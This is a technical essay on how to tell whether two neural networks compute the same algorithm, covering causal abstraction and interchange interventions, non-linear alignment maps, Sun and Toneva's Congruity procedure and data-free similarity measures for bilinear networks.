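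Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects either both match or both fail to match. Researchers found no groups of units that corresponded to the intermediate judgements of whether each pair matches, but they found both judgements after rotating a hidden layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the usual way to find such rotations. The method uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

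### What the requirement removes

Suppose we add a third unit to F that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), the same as E's first unit, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. F now contains m, and a method that matches neurons by their activations would match the new unit exactly to E's first unit. But changing the new unit's value never changes F's answer, so F still fails the test. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The extra unit fails the second condition.

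The requirement also rules out a machine that stores all of E's activations for the eight inputs and plays back the right set each time. Its activations match E's perfectly, but if we change the first unit during playback, the answer stays the same because it comes from the recording.

Some of the distinctions intervention makes are more debatable. The two ReLU networks discussed earlier differ only in the weight between two units that are never on together, which is 3 in one network and 300 in the other. An interchange intervention can tell the networks apart, but only by combining activations that never occur together on a real input. Whether the networks should count as different depends on whether we care about states they can't reach without intervention.

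Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, arrive at a similar pair of requirements from the philosophy of consciousness. They want to know which computational properties a system has by itself, whatever labels an observer gives its states, and they propose two criteria:

- *System-intrinsic instantiation.* One must be able to specify the property without an observer's labelling, and it must survive any relabelling of the system's variables that preserves their structure.
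- *Causal-dynamical organisation under intervention.* The property must rest on variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show in how the system responds when someone changes those variables.

System-intrinsic instantiation is an invariance requirement, like invariance to the order of neurons, while causal-dynamical organisation is a discrimination requirement. Ma and Kanai use the latter to exclude recordings, which respond wrongly to intervention, and lookup tables, which have no organised set of interacting variables. A strip of two metals that bends when heated responds reliably to intervention, but it also fails the requirement because, described simply, it has only one variable. Taken literally, the requirement that variables constrain one another is stricter than causal abstraction. Influence in E runs only from input to output, so its variables don't constrain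 one another, but E still implements and-then-or under causal abstraction.

Ma and Kanai present these criteria as necessary but not sufficient for a computational property to matter to consciousness. They accept that researchers must choose a system's boundary, its variables and the allowed interventions before applying the criteria. They argue that this choice, unlike a choice of labels, can be wrong, because it predicts effects that an experiment may fail to find.

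### Unrestricted alignment maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be rotations, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible map of each layer, which is the same freedom as Wentworth's coordinate freedom. They prove that a network then implements *every* algorithm for its task under five conditions:

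- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values arising from real inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

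F shows how this can happen. It breaks the condition about information, because its hidden layer has the same activations for 110 and 001. To fix this, we add three hidden units that copy a, b and c, with outgoing weights of zero. Now all eight inputs have different activations, and we can build an alignment map as a table. The map gives each input's activations two labels, the value of m and the input itself. An intervention that changes m creates a new pair of labels, such as "m = 0, input 110". No real input has this pair, so we can assign it to activations for which F gives the answer that and-then-or requires. With this map, F passes all 64 tests.

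The agreement here comes entirely from the table. F computes its answer as before and never uses the copied bits, but the map uses them to look up which state to put the network in. The requirement was meant to exclude information that nothing downstream uses, but an unrestricted map lets it back in. Sutter and colleagues' proof applies the same idea layer by layer.

Geiger and colleagues see Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine, under a suitable mapping. A common reply was that the system must also behave correctly in situations that don't actually occur. Interchange interventions test this requirement, and the theorem shows that it isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

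Proving that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one restricted to orthogonal transformations, and a non-linear one built from a reversible neural network.

**Comparing pairs.** The first task was again to judge whether two pairs are alike, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy for the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with linear maps doesn't establish that the network no longer stored the variables there in a usable form. Even in networks with random weights, accuracy reached more than 80% with the most complex maps. An algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map,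 and further tests suggested that the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough for this algorithm.

The other task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other, by naming the recipient. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the weights were random, non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size at perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They could also align it, less accurately, with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

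The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map reached almost perfect accuracy before, during and after this change, so we cannot tell from its score when the model learned. The linear map's score followed the model's performance much more closely.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They show that a high score can come from the map instead of the network. However, when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model represents the order of names should have worked for new names too.

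### Many explanations of one network

Even without such powerful maps, more than one explanation can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits and search thoroughly for explanations. They used two strategies common in interpretability research.

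In the circuit-first approach, they deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The algorithm-first search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate variables. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

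As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

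These totals overstate how much the explanations differ in method. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and an algorithm counts twice if it fits in two places. The circuit readings only have to fit the activations, so they may not hold up under intervention. The result for the two algorithms is more troubling because both passed the intervention test in the same network.

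If a network can implement two algorithms at once, "these networks implement a common algorithm" isn't an equivalence relation. Suppose X implements both P and Q, Y implements only P, and Z implements only Q. Then X shares an algorithm with Y and also with Z, but Y and Z share none. (Interpretive equivalence, which Sun and Toneva propose, compares all the implementations of an algorithm instead.)

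### Restricting the maps or accepting several explanations

One reply to both difficulties is to restrict the alignment maps. If we allow only linear maps, for example, we reject F however many unused units we add to it. The change that an interchange makes to the hidden layer then depends linearly on the difference between the two runs, so swapping base and source exactly reverses the change.

With the base 000 and the source 111, and-then-or requires the output 1, so the sum of F's two original units must fall from 2 to below ½, a drop of more than 1½. Under a linear map, swapping the base and the source reverses this change. The sum then rises from 0 to more than 1½, and F outputs 0. But and-then-or requires 1 here too, because c is still 1, so no linear map can pass both tests.

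This example also suggests that allowing every invertible linear map does less harm here than in similarity measures, where it makes all sufficiently wide layers look alike. In an intervention test, the later layers stay fixed and limit what a linear map can achieve. A search restricted to orthogonal maps could accept a network and reject a rescaled copy of it, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes which directions are at right angles.

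Nobody has shown that networks always store variables linearly. Small recurrent networks can learn to store each symbol in a sequence as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear representation, though this may partly be because most researchers search with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes and never resolved it.

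Geiger and colleagues would keep the permissive definition of implementation but expect a good explanation to predict what the network does on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. The failure on new names supports this view. They also stress that the maps are hard to learn, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object and not of most of the other cases that Sutter and colleagues tried. Generalization is probably a better test than difficulty of learning, although its result depends on which new inputs one chooses. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on unseen sentences that used familiar names.

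The other reply is to accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues say this may be fine if each one lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Those who want a unique explanation could require it to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the choice to one, because several in these experiments were equally simple.

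Someone who wants to control one network can reasonably accept several explanations of it. This is less satisfactory for comparing two networks, because an explanation that fits both no longer shows that they work in the same way.

### What finite experiments can establish

Even with a fixed alignment map, nobody can try every intervention on a large network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims about a network's internals a finite number of interventions can establish, and how many are needed. The preprint is very new and hasn't been peer-reviewed, so its theorems and results need independent checking.

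In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether the bits so far contained an odd number of ones. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. The researchers let a network read three bits, replaced some of its hidden units' activations with those produced by another three bits, and then let it read three more. The intervention succeeded if the final answer was right for the inserted bits followed by the last three. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

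| Units in the smallest sufficient set | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many units carry the answer. The difference in set sizes is weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, because splitting E's first unit into two identical halves would increase the smallest sufficient set for m from one unit to two without changing the method. The sizes also depend on the 90% threshold, so two networks whose best pairs succeed 89% and 91% of the time appear in different rows.

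To work out how much evidence a claim needs, He and colleagues define an information distance, D*. They consider all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the actual network. D* is the average evidence per trial against that mechanism, in terms of KL divergence, when the experimenter divides the trials between the available interventions as well as possible:

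D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ).

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use intervention a, Pₐ is the distribution of results for the actual network, and P′ₐ is the distribution for a mechanism θ′ that makes the claim false. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since there may be no single closest mechanism.)

If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to assert it for the actual network, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.0167, and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the gap is a fifth as large, D* is about 0.00057, and the minimum is about 5,200 trials, almost thirty times as many.

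D* also depends on what the experimenter can observe. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward one with identical outputs at a given delay. If tests only set the input and read the output at that delay, D* is zero for any claim on which the two networks differ. Recording a single internal unit gave 20 to 1 odds in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

Showing that a set of components is the smallest sufficient one is much harder than showing that it is sufficient. One can show that two components are enough by finding such a pair and testing it, but showing that nothing smaller is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, ruling out all single attention heads took about 1,000 interventions, while ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

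He and colleagues registered 223 claims that a certain number of heads is enough, along with the expected cost of each, before testing them. They confirmed 220, and the cost was within the predicted range for 89% of these. For recalling the capitals of countries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each needed exactly three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

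This kind of guarantee doesn't solve the problem with alignment maps, because the same method can certify that a contrived non-linear map succeeds more than 90% of the time even if the map describes the network poorly.

The wording of a claim of sameness also matters. If the claim is that two networks have exactly the same success rate under an intervention, D* is zero, because networks arbitrarily close to the actual ones can have slightly different rates, which makes the claim false. Experiments can establish that two rates differ, or that they are within a stated tolerance of each other, but never that they are equal. As before, a tolerance can break transitivity, but classifying each network on its own does not. Experiments can certify that two networks are in the same class, for example because their smallest sufficient sets at 90% have the same size, but the amount of experimentation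 needed grows without limit as a network gets closer to the boundary between classes.

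## Comparing all the implementations of an algorithm

One network can implement two different algorithms, so finding an algorithm that fits two networks doesn't show that they work in the same way. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by comparing sets of networks. They call an algorithmic explanation of a network an interpretation, and they call any network that the explanation fits an implementation of that interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

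For example, E implements and-then-or, while F computes (a or c) and (b or c). If we allow only linear alignment maps, F doesn't implement and-then-or, so the two algorithms don't have all the same implementations and aren't equivalent. They still wouldn't be equivalent if a third network implemented both.

This relation is transitive because it requires two sets to be equal. For approximate matches, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest member of the other set. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but treating sets within a tolerance of each other as equivalent would break transitivity here too.

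Applying the principle requires choosing which alignment maps to allow and how to measure the distance between two implementations. Both sets of implementations must also consist of networks with the same units. If the two networks have different architectures, Sun and Toneva suggest using the architecture on which each interpretation's implementations vary least, provided it can implement both interpretations.

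We can describe the set of all implementations of an algorithm without knowing the algorithm, by starting with one implementation and specifying the changes that always produce another. Suppose network E has an extra unit that never affects the answer, and we don't know that E computes and-then-or. Any change to that unit gives another implementation of whatever E implements. Sun and Toneva's intuition is that if two models share an interpretation, suitable changes to one can make its representations look like the other's.

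### Why the level of detail must be fixed

It would be simpler to say that two networks share an algorithm if they match at *some* level of detail. But Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks with equal outputs on a task would then count as the same. They give three versions of this result:

- *A common description.* We can describe each network as a single step from input to output, and the two descriptions are identical.
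- *A common implementation.* A third network can run both networks in parallel and average their outputs. Both networks are then abstractions of the third.
- *A translation between activations.* If each network has an unused unit, a reversible translation connects the two. A single real number can encode any list of real numbers, for example by interleaving their digits, so one unused unit has room for all the activations of the other network.

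The result about a common implementation is weaker than it looks, because its proof covers only interventions on the input and output. Suppose we run E and F in parallel on the input 000 and set E's first unit to 1. E's half outputs 1 and F's half outputs 0, which average to ½, but the output should be 1 under and-then-or. The parallel network would therefore not count as an implementation of and-then-or under a definition that includes interventions on hidden units.

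The single-step description is harder to exclude, because it legitimately describes any network. This is a strong argument that researchers have to fix the level of description in advance. The translation result resembles Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and Sun and Toneva draw the same lesson, that a definition must restrict the alignment maps.

We can make the definition as fine or as coarse as we like by choosing the level. If the interpretation is a network's entire computation and we allow only one alignment map, that network is the only implementation. At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the single-step description and we allow every map, every network with the right outputs is an implementation. Sun and Toneva call the greatest distance between two implementations of an interpretation its interpretive compression, κ.

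### Conditions in terms of representations

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva look for conditions that researchers can check on the two networks' representations. They define a representation distance r by predicting all of one network's hidden activations from the other's with the best linear map, doing the same in the other direction, and taking the larger error. The linear maps must never lengthen a vector. If d is the distance between the interpretations, the two main results are

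d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + r + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d ≥ (r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

The upper bound is meant as a sufficient condition for equivalence, since similar representations imply similar interpretations if the other terms are small. The lower bound is meant as a necessary condition. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

- The two networks' outputs differ by less than Δ on the task.
- In each network, a linear map can predict the output from any layer, and another can predict any layer from the output, with errors below δ₁ in the first network and δ₂ in the second.
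- Changing an implementation changes its representation by at most L times as much.
- The distance between implementations depends only on quantities that the representations determine to within ω.
- For the upper bound, the first network's architecture has an implementation of the second interpretation whose layers also satisfy the prediction condition.

The upper bound is not very informative if an interpretation's implementations differ greatly from one another, because κ is then large even when the two networks' representations are identical.

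The lower bound has a worse problem, because it holds for any two interpretations and so doesn't give a useful necessary condition. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves, from the same assumptions about outputs and prediction, that r is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is therefore never positive, and the bound only requires a distance to be at least zero or some negative number.

The cause is the assumption that each layer can be predicted from the output, which ties every layer of both networks to nearly the same outputs. This assumption is also hard to satisfy. E's hidden activations are (1, 0) on the input 110 and (0, 1) on 001, and both sum to 1. Any prediction from the sum is therefore the same for both inputs, and is off by at least about 0.71 on one of them. F has the same problem on the inputs 010 and 100. If we measure the error on the worst input, δ₁ + δ₂ is at least 1.41 for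 these two networks, the length of E's longest activation vector. The case for using representations therefore depends mostly on experiments.

### The Congruity procedure

Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, estimates whether representations can distinguish the implementations of two interpretations. It works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its output on the task.
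2. Measure the representation distance between the first network's two variants, between the second network's two variants, and between one variant of each network.
3. Give a network a point if its own two variants are no further apart than the variants from different networks.
4. Repeat this for n rounds and add up the points, s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks have the same implementations, sampled in the same way, each network should get its point about half the time. Then s/n is close to 1, and so is the score. If each network's variants are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, both networks get a point every round, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

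Here is a run of five rounds with invented distances.

| Round | Within the first network | Within the second network | Between the networks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is 8 points, so s/n is 1.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

With few rounds, even identical networks tend to score below 1, because s/n differs from 1 by chance and a difference in either direction lowers the score. If all orders of the three distances are equally likely, the average score over ten rounds is about 0.8.

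Adding the two networks' points together can also hide a difference. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, and each of the second network's variants is at a distance of 1 from them, in directions at right angles to one another. The second network's variants are then about 1.41 apart. The first network gets a point every round and the second never does, so s/n is 1 and the score is a perfect 1, although no variant of one network is close to any variant of the other. Reporting the two networks' points separately would reveal the difference.

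Sun and Toneva also state a lower bound on how often a network gets its point. As printed, the bound is 100% for any two interpretations. This is wrong for identical interpretations, where the true rate is about 50%. The proof works only if the two interpretations are further apart than two implementations of the same interpretation can be.

### Six ways to detect a permutation

To test the procedure where the right answer is known, Sun and Toneva built transformers that judge whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand. Four begin by sorting the list and differ in what they check next:

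- whether the differences between neighbours are all equal;
- whether, with the list in descending order, adding each number's position to it always gives the same result;
- whether the sums of neighbours are equal after interleaving the list with its reverse;
- whether odd and even numbers alternate.

The other two methods look for duplicates. The first checks directly for two equal numbers and then compares sums of neighbours. The second replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeated counts. With only three numbers, for instance, the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which repeats 1.

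Sun and Toneva wrote the methods in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and compiled each program into a transformer. They then made variants with a training method from Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers with known circuits. The method starts with a new, random transformer and trains it to meet three conditions:

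- It gives the right outputs.
- Interchange interventions on the parts that correspond to the program's variables change its output as they change the program's.
- Interchange interventions on any other part leave its output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues show that without the last condition, other parts of the network can do some of the computation even though the intended parts respond correctly. With that condition, the other parts can still add a constant to the output, because swapping in activations from another input doesn't reveal a contribution that is the same for all inputs.

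Sun and Toneva trained 100 variants of each method, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between implementations of the same method. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting methods and the other two.

The 0.43 is an average over the four-by-four block of comparisons. If that includes the four comparisons of a method with itself, and those scored close to 1, comparisons between different sorting methods averaged only about 0.24. Whether these methods are the same algorithm depends on how much the final check matters, and an intermediate score reasonably describes methods that share one step but not the next.

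These hand-built methods test discrimination in a way that behavioural benchmarks can't, but the test may be easy. Training forced each variant to store its program's intermediate values in known layers. Networks that learn the task without this constraint may store their intermediate values less regularly, and the differences between their methods may be harder to detect.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also tried Congruity on GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was indirect-object identification, which Sutter and colleagues also used. For example, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already studied the circuits for this task in both model families, and Sun and Toneva treated those findings as the correct answer.

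*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna et al., 2024) describes the Pythia circuit in three steps. First, some attention heads detect that a name occurs twice. Others then use this to steer attention away from the repeated name. In the last step, some heads copy the remaining name to the output, and others lower the probability of names that have already appeared. The heads that lower probabilities hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit by acting on the correct name, but they help in Pythia because both names are already likely and the heads mostly suppress the repeated one.

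Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles. They measured representation distances on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, but it was higher between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that these models may have similar name-copying heads.

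The averages match the earlier circuit studies, but they are only moderate evidence that Congruity detects algorithms. Models in the same family share an architecture and a training setup, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva point out that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, so similarity in size alone can't explain the result. A more decisive test would compare models with the same architecture and training data but different algorithms.

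The scores within families are also surprisingly high. All variants of one language model have the same weights, so one would expect them to be closer to each other than to variants of a larger model. Both models would then get most of their points, and the score would be low. The high scores may mean that replacing the unused heads changes the representations a lot. They could also be high because one model gets nearly all its points and the other nearly none.

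The agreement with earlier work is also looser than it seems. Tigges and colleagues found that the circuits for this task in the larger models use duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word, while the circuit in Pythia-160M doesn't. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers who want to understand the task in Pythia-2.8b need only interpret Pythia-160M, but an explanation transferred from the smaller model would leave these heads out. High congruity can therefore justify transferring the broad steps of an explanation, but not its details.

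### Next-word prediction and parts of speech

In the last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2. The first was predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in 100 sentences from the web. The second was naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "tree:noun; run:verb". They expected the tasks to be most alike where predicting a token depends mainly on grammar.

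Congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 across all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was clearly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, as Sun and Toneva had expected. It was only slightly higher for opening brackets and for punctuation in general. Sun and Toneva suggest that people place commas partly for emphasis, which depends on meaning as well as grammar.

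This is the weakest of the three experiments because nobody knows the right answer. The 0.48 for all tokens is higher than the average among the sorting methods, which all solve the same task. The bounds also don't apply, since they assume both networks do the same task with nearly equal outputs.

### Whether the procedure needs a correct circuit

Changing only the components outside a circuit seems to require finding the circuit first, which is computationally hard. Sun and Toneva answer that the hard part is finding the *smallest* circuit. Congruity requires finding only some components that don't affect the output when removed one at a time, and quick methods exist for this.

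This makes the procedure practical, but components that are unimportant one at a time can be important together. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two identical units is on. Removing either unit doesn't change the output, but removing both breaks the network. Language models may contain similar backups. Tigges and colleagues found that when an attention head lost its role during training, other heads took it over, and they think self-repair may help keep performance stable.

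A circuit can also omit something important. Tigges and colleagues accepted circuits that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance, and they point out that nobody has a definitive way to check that a circuit is complete. Méloux and colleagues found that a network can contain several circuits for the same behaviour, so two researchers could start from different circuits, change different components and get different scores for the same pair of networks.

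Sun and Toneva accept that the level of detail Congruity compares depends entirely on the changes used to make the variants. So although researchers don't have to name the algorithm, they still have to decide which changes would preserve it.

### What the linear distance ignores

The representation distance also affects which networks Congruity can distinguish. Since the linear maps in its definition can't lengthen a vector, the distance between two hidden layers is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one set of activations into the other. Doubling all of a layer's activations therefore makes the distance nonzero, and so does rescaling one neuron, as in network C. So the distance meets the requirement about reordering neurons but not the one about rescaling them.

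Sun and Toneva describe the measure in their experiments as a learned linear regression. GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position in its residual stream, so if each of the 200 sentences supplied one activation vector, a regression without the limit on length could fit the data exactly even if the two networks worked differently. Limiting the map or testing it on new sentences would prevent this.

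They chose a linear measure because evidence suggests that networks represent many concepts linearly. For more complex tasks, they suggest first applying a non-linear function to the circuit's activations, which their framework allows. The measure could then detect non-linear similarities, but a flexible enough function could also create similarity that isn't in the networks, as non-linear alignment maps did for language models with random weights.

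### Whether the variants represent all implementations

The principle concerns *every* implementation, but variants of one network may include only a small fraction of them. In the permutation experiment, Sun and Toneva trained new networks of different sizes, so the variants were fairly diverse. For the language models, they kept all the weights and changed only the outputs of unused heads. Such variants can't show what happens when a model performs the same steps with different heads or in different layers. Success on the permutation task is therefore weak evidence that the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia were diverse enough.

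If sampling is narrow, the variants of each network stay close to the original, so two networks with the same algorithm can look different. A low similarity score is then poor evidence that the algorithms differ.

Sun and Toneva do analyse how many changes are needed to estimate κ. Suppose C small regions cover the whole set of implementations, and a random change lands in the least likely region with probability p. To estimate κ accurately with a failure probability of at most η, it is enough to sample

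m ≥ (ln C + ln(1/η)) / p

changes. With 100 regions, p = 0.001 and η = 5%, this is about 7,600 changes, while the language-model experiment used ten variants per model. The number needed for a reliable congruity score could be smaller, since κ depends on the two most distant implementations and the score depends on typical ones.

The formula also assumes that the allowed changes can reach every implementation. If they can't reach some region, p is zero and no number of samples is enough. Researchers can't check this assumption without knowing something about the implementations they haven't sampled.

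## Three criteria that force a change of architecture

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia on 200 sentences, so they could have missed a difference that appears only on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure without this weakness. They state three criteria and argue that every existing measure fails at least one:

- *Dataset independence*: the score depends on the networks and not on a sample of inputs.
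- *Symmetry invariance*: the score ignores every change to the weights that leaves the function the same.
- *Tractable scalability*: researchers can compute the score efficiently, even for very large networks.

The main reason to require dataset independence is that a network may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. Such a network can look normal on any ordinary test set. Scalability is a reason to avoid sampling, because halving the error of a sampled average takes four times as many samples.

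Symmetry invariance covers more than reordering and rescaling neurons. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say it shouldn't matter whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several. Taken literally, this means the measure can't distinguish between methods of computing the same function. Suppose we give network A from the opening example a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero. Changing its weights can then turn it into the three-unit network that computes |x| by D's method. The function stays the same, so the change can't affect a measure that meets the criterion.

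### How the criteria eliminate existing measures

The cosine of the weights needs no data and takes little compute, but it fails on symmetry, as we saw with networks A and B. It can still help track one network through training, because training doesn't suddenly reshuffle the neurons.

Comparing outputs is symmetric, but the result depends on the choice of inputs. A and D, for example, agree on every input between −10 and 10. Comparing activations, as CKA does, also depends on the inputs, and it isn't fully invariant because two networks can spread the same computation differently across their layers. Interchange interventions and Congruity aren't dataset-independent either, because researchers apply them to sampled inputs.

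Functional equivalence meets the first two criteria, but for ordinary networks it fails the third. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that one can efficiently decide whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers the problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when small differences in output are allowed, since *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks ever differ by a given amount is NP-complete.

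| Measure | Dataset independence | Symmetry invariance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights | yes | no | yes |
| Outputs on sampled inputs | no | yes | limited precision |
| Activations on sampled inputs | no | in part | limited precision |
| Functional equivalence of ReLU networks | yes | yes | no |

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that current networks do not appear to admit a measure that meets all three criteria. The complexity results support this conclusion but don't prove it, since they concern the hardest cases and a yes-or-no verdict about every input. An average over inputs may be easier to compute. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. For sufficiently wide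 networks, this takes much less computation than sampling to the same accuracy. A similar estimate for the product of two networks' outputs would give a data-free similarity score for ordinary networks. So far the method works only for networks with random weights, and the team writes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it must handle trained networks to be of practical use.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* proposes a measure for ReLU networks that removes differences of scale and then averages the distance between optimally matched neurons. Reordering or rescaling neurons therefore doesn't affect the result. But a measure that matches neurons would generally treat A and the three-unit network as different, which violates the broad version of symmetry invariance.

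### Networks built from multiplications

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues keep the criteria and change the networks. They use bilinear layers, which have no activation function. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together:

y = U(Lx ⊙ Rx).

Here L, R and U are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input x includes a constant entry of 1, so a layer can also output single inputs and constants. Sharkey (2023) argued for such layers in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* because they are much easier to analyse mathematically. Attention needs a similar change. Ordinary attention turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, while the bilinear version multiplies two sets of scores instead.

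A network built this way computes a polynomial. Two polynomials that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere, so they can't differ in the way A and D do. With several inputs, the same holds if they agree on a region with nonzero volume. Two polynomials can still be very close in one region and far apart in another, so a polynomial network can have a backdoor too.

### Three networks that multiply two numbers

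For a layer with one output, the weight tensor is a table that lists the weight the layer gives each product of two inputs. The entry for xⱼ times xₖ is the sum of UₕLₕⱼRₕₖ over the hidden units h. A layer with several outputs has one table per output.

Here are three bilinear networks that compute x₁x₂:

- *Direct*: (x₁)(x₂)
- *Swapped*: (x₂)(x₁)
- *Squares*: ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The last one works because the two squares differ by 4x₁x₂.

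| Network | x₁·x₁ | x₁·x₂ | x₂·x₁ | x₂·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squares | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Any of them, symmetrised | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Before symmetrisation, the cosine between the direct and swapped tensors is 0, and the cosine between the direct and squares tensors is about 0.71. Symmetrisation replaces the entries for x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₁ with their average. This leaves the output unchanged, because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, and gives all three networks the same tensor.

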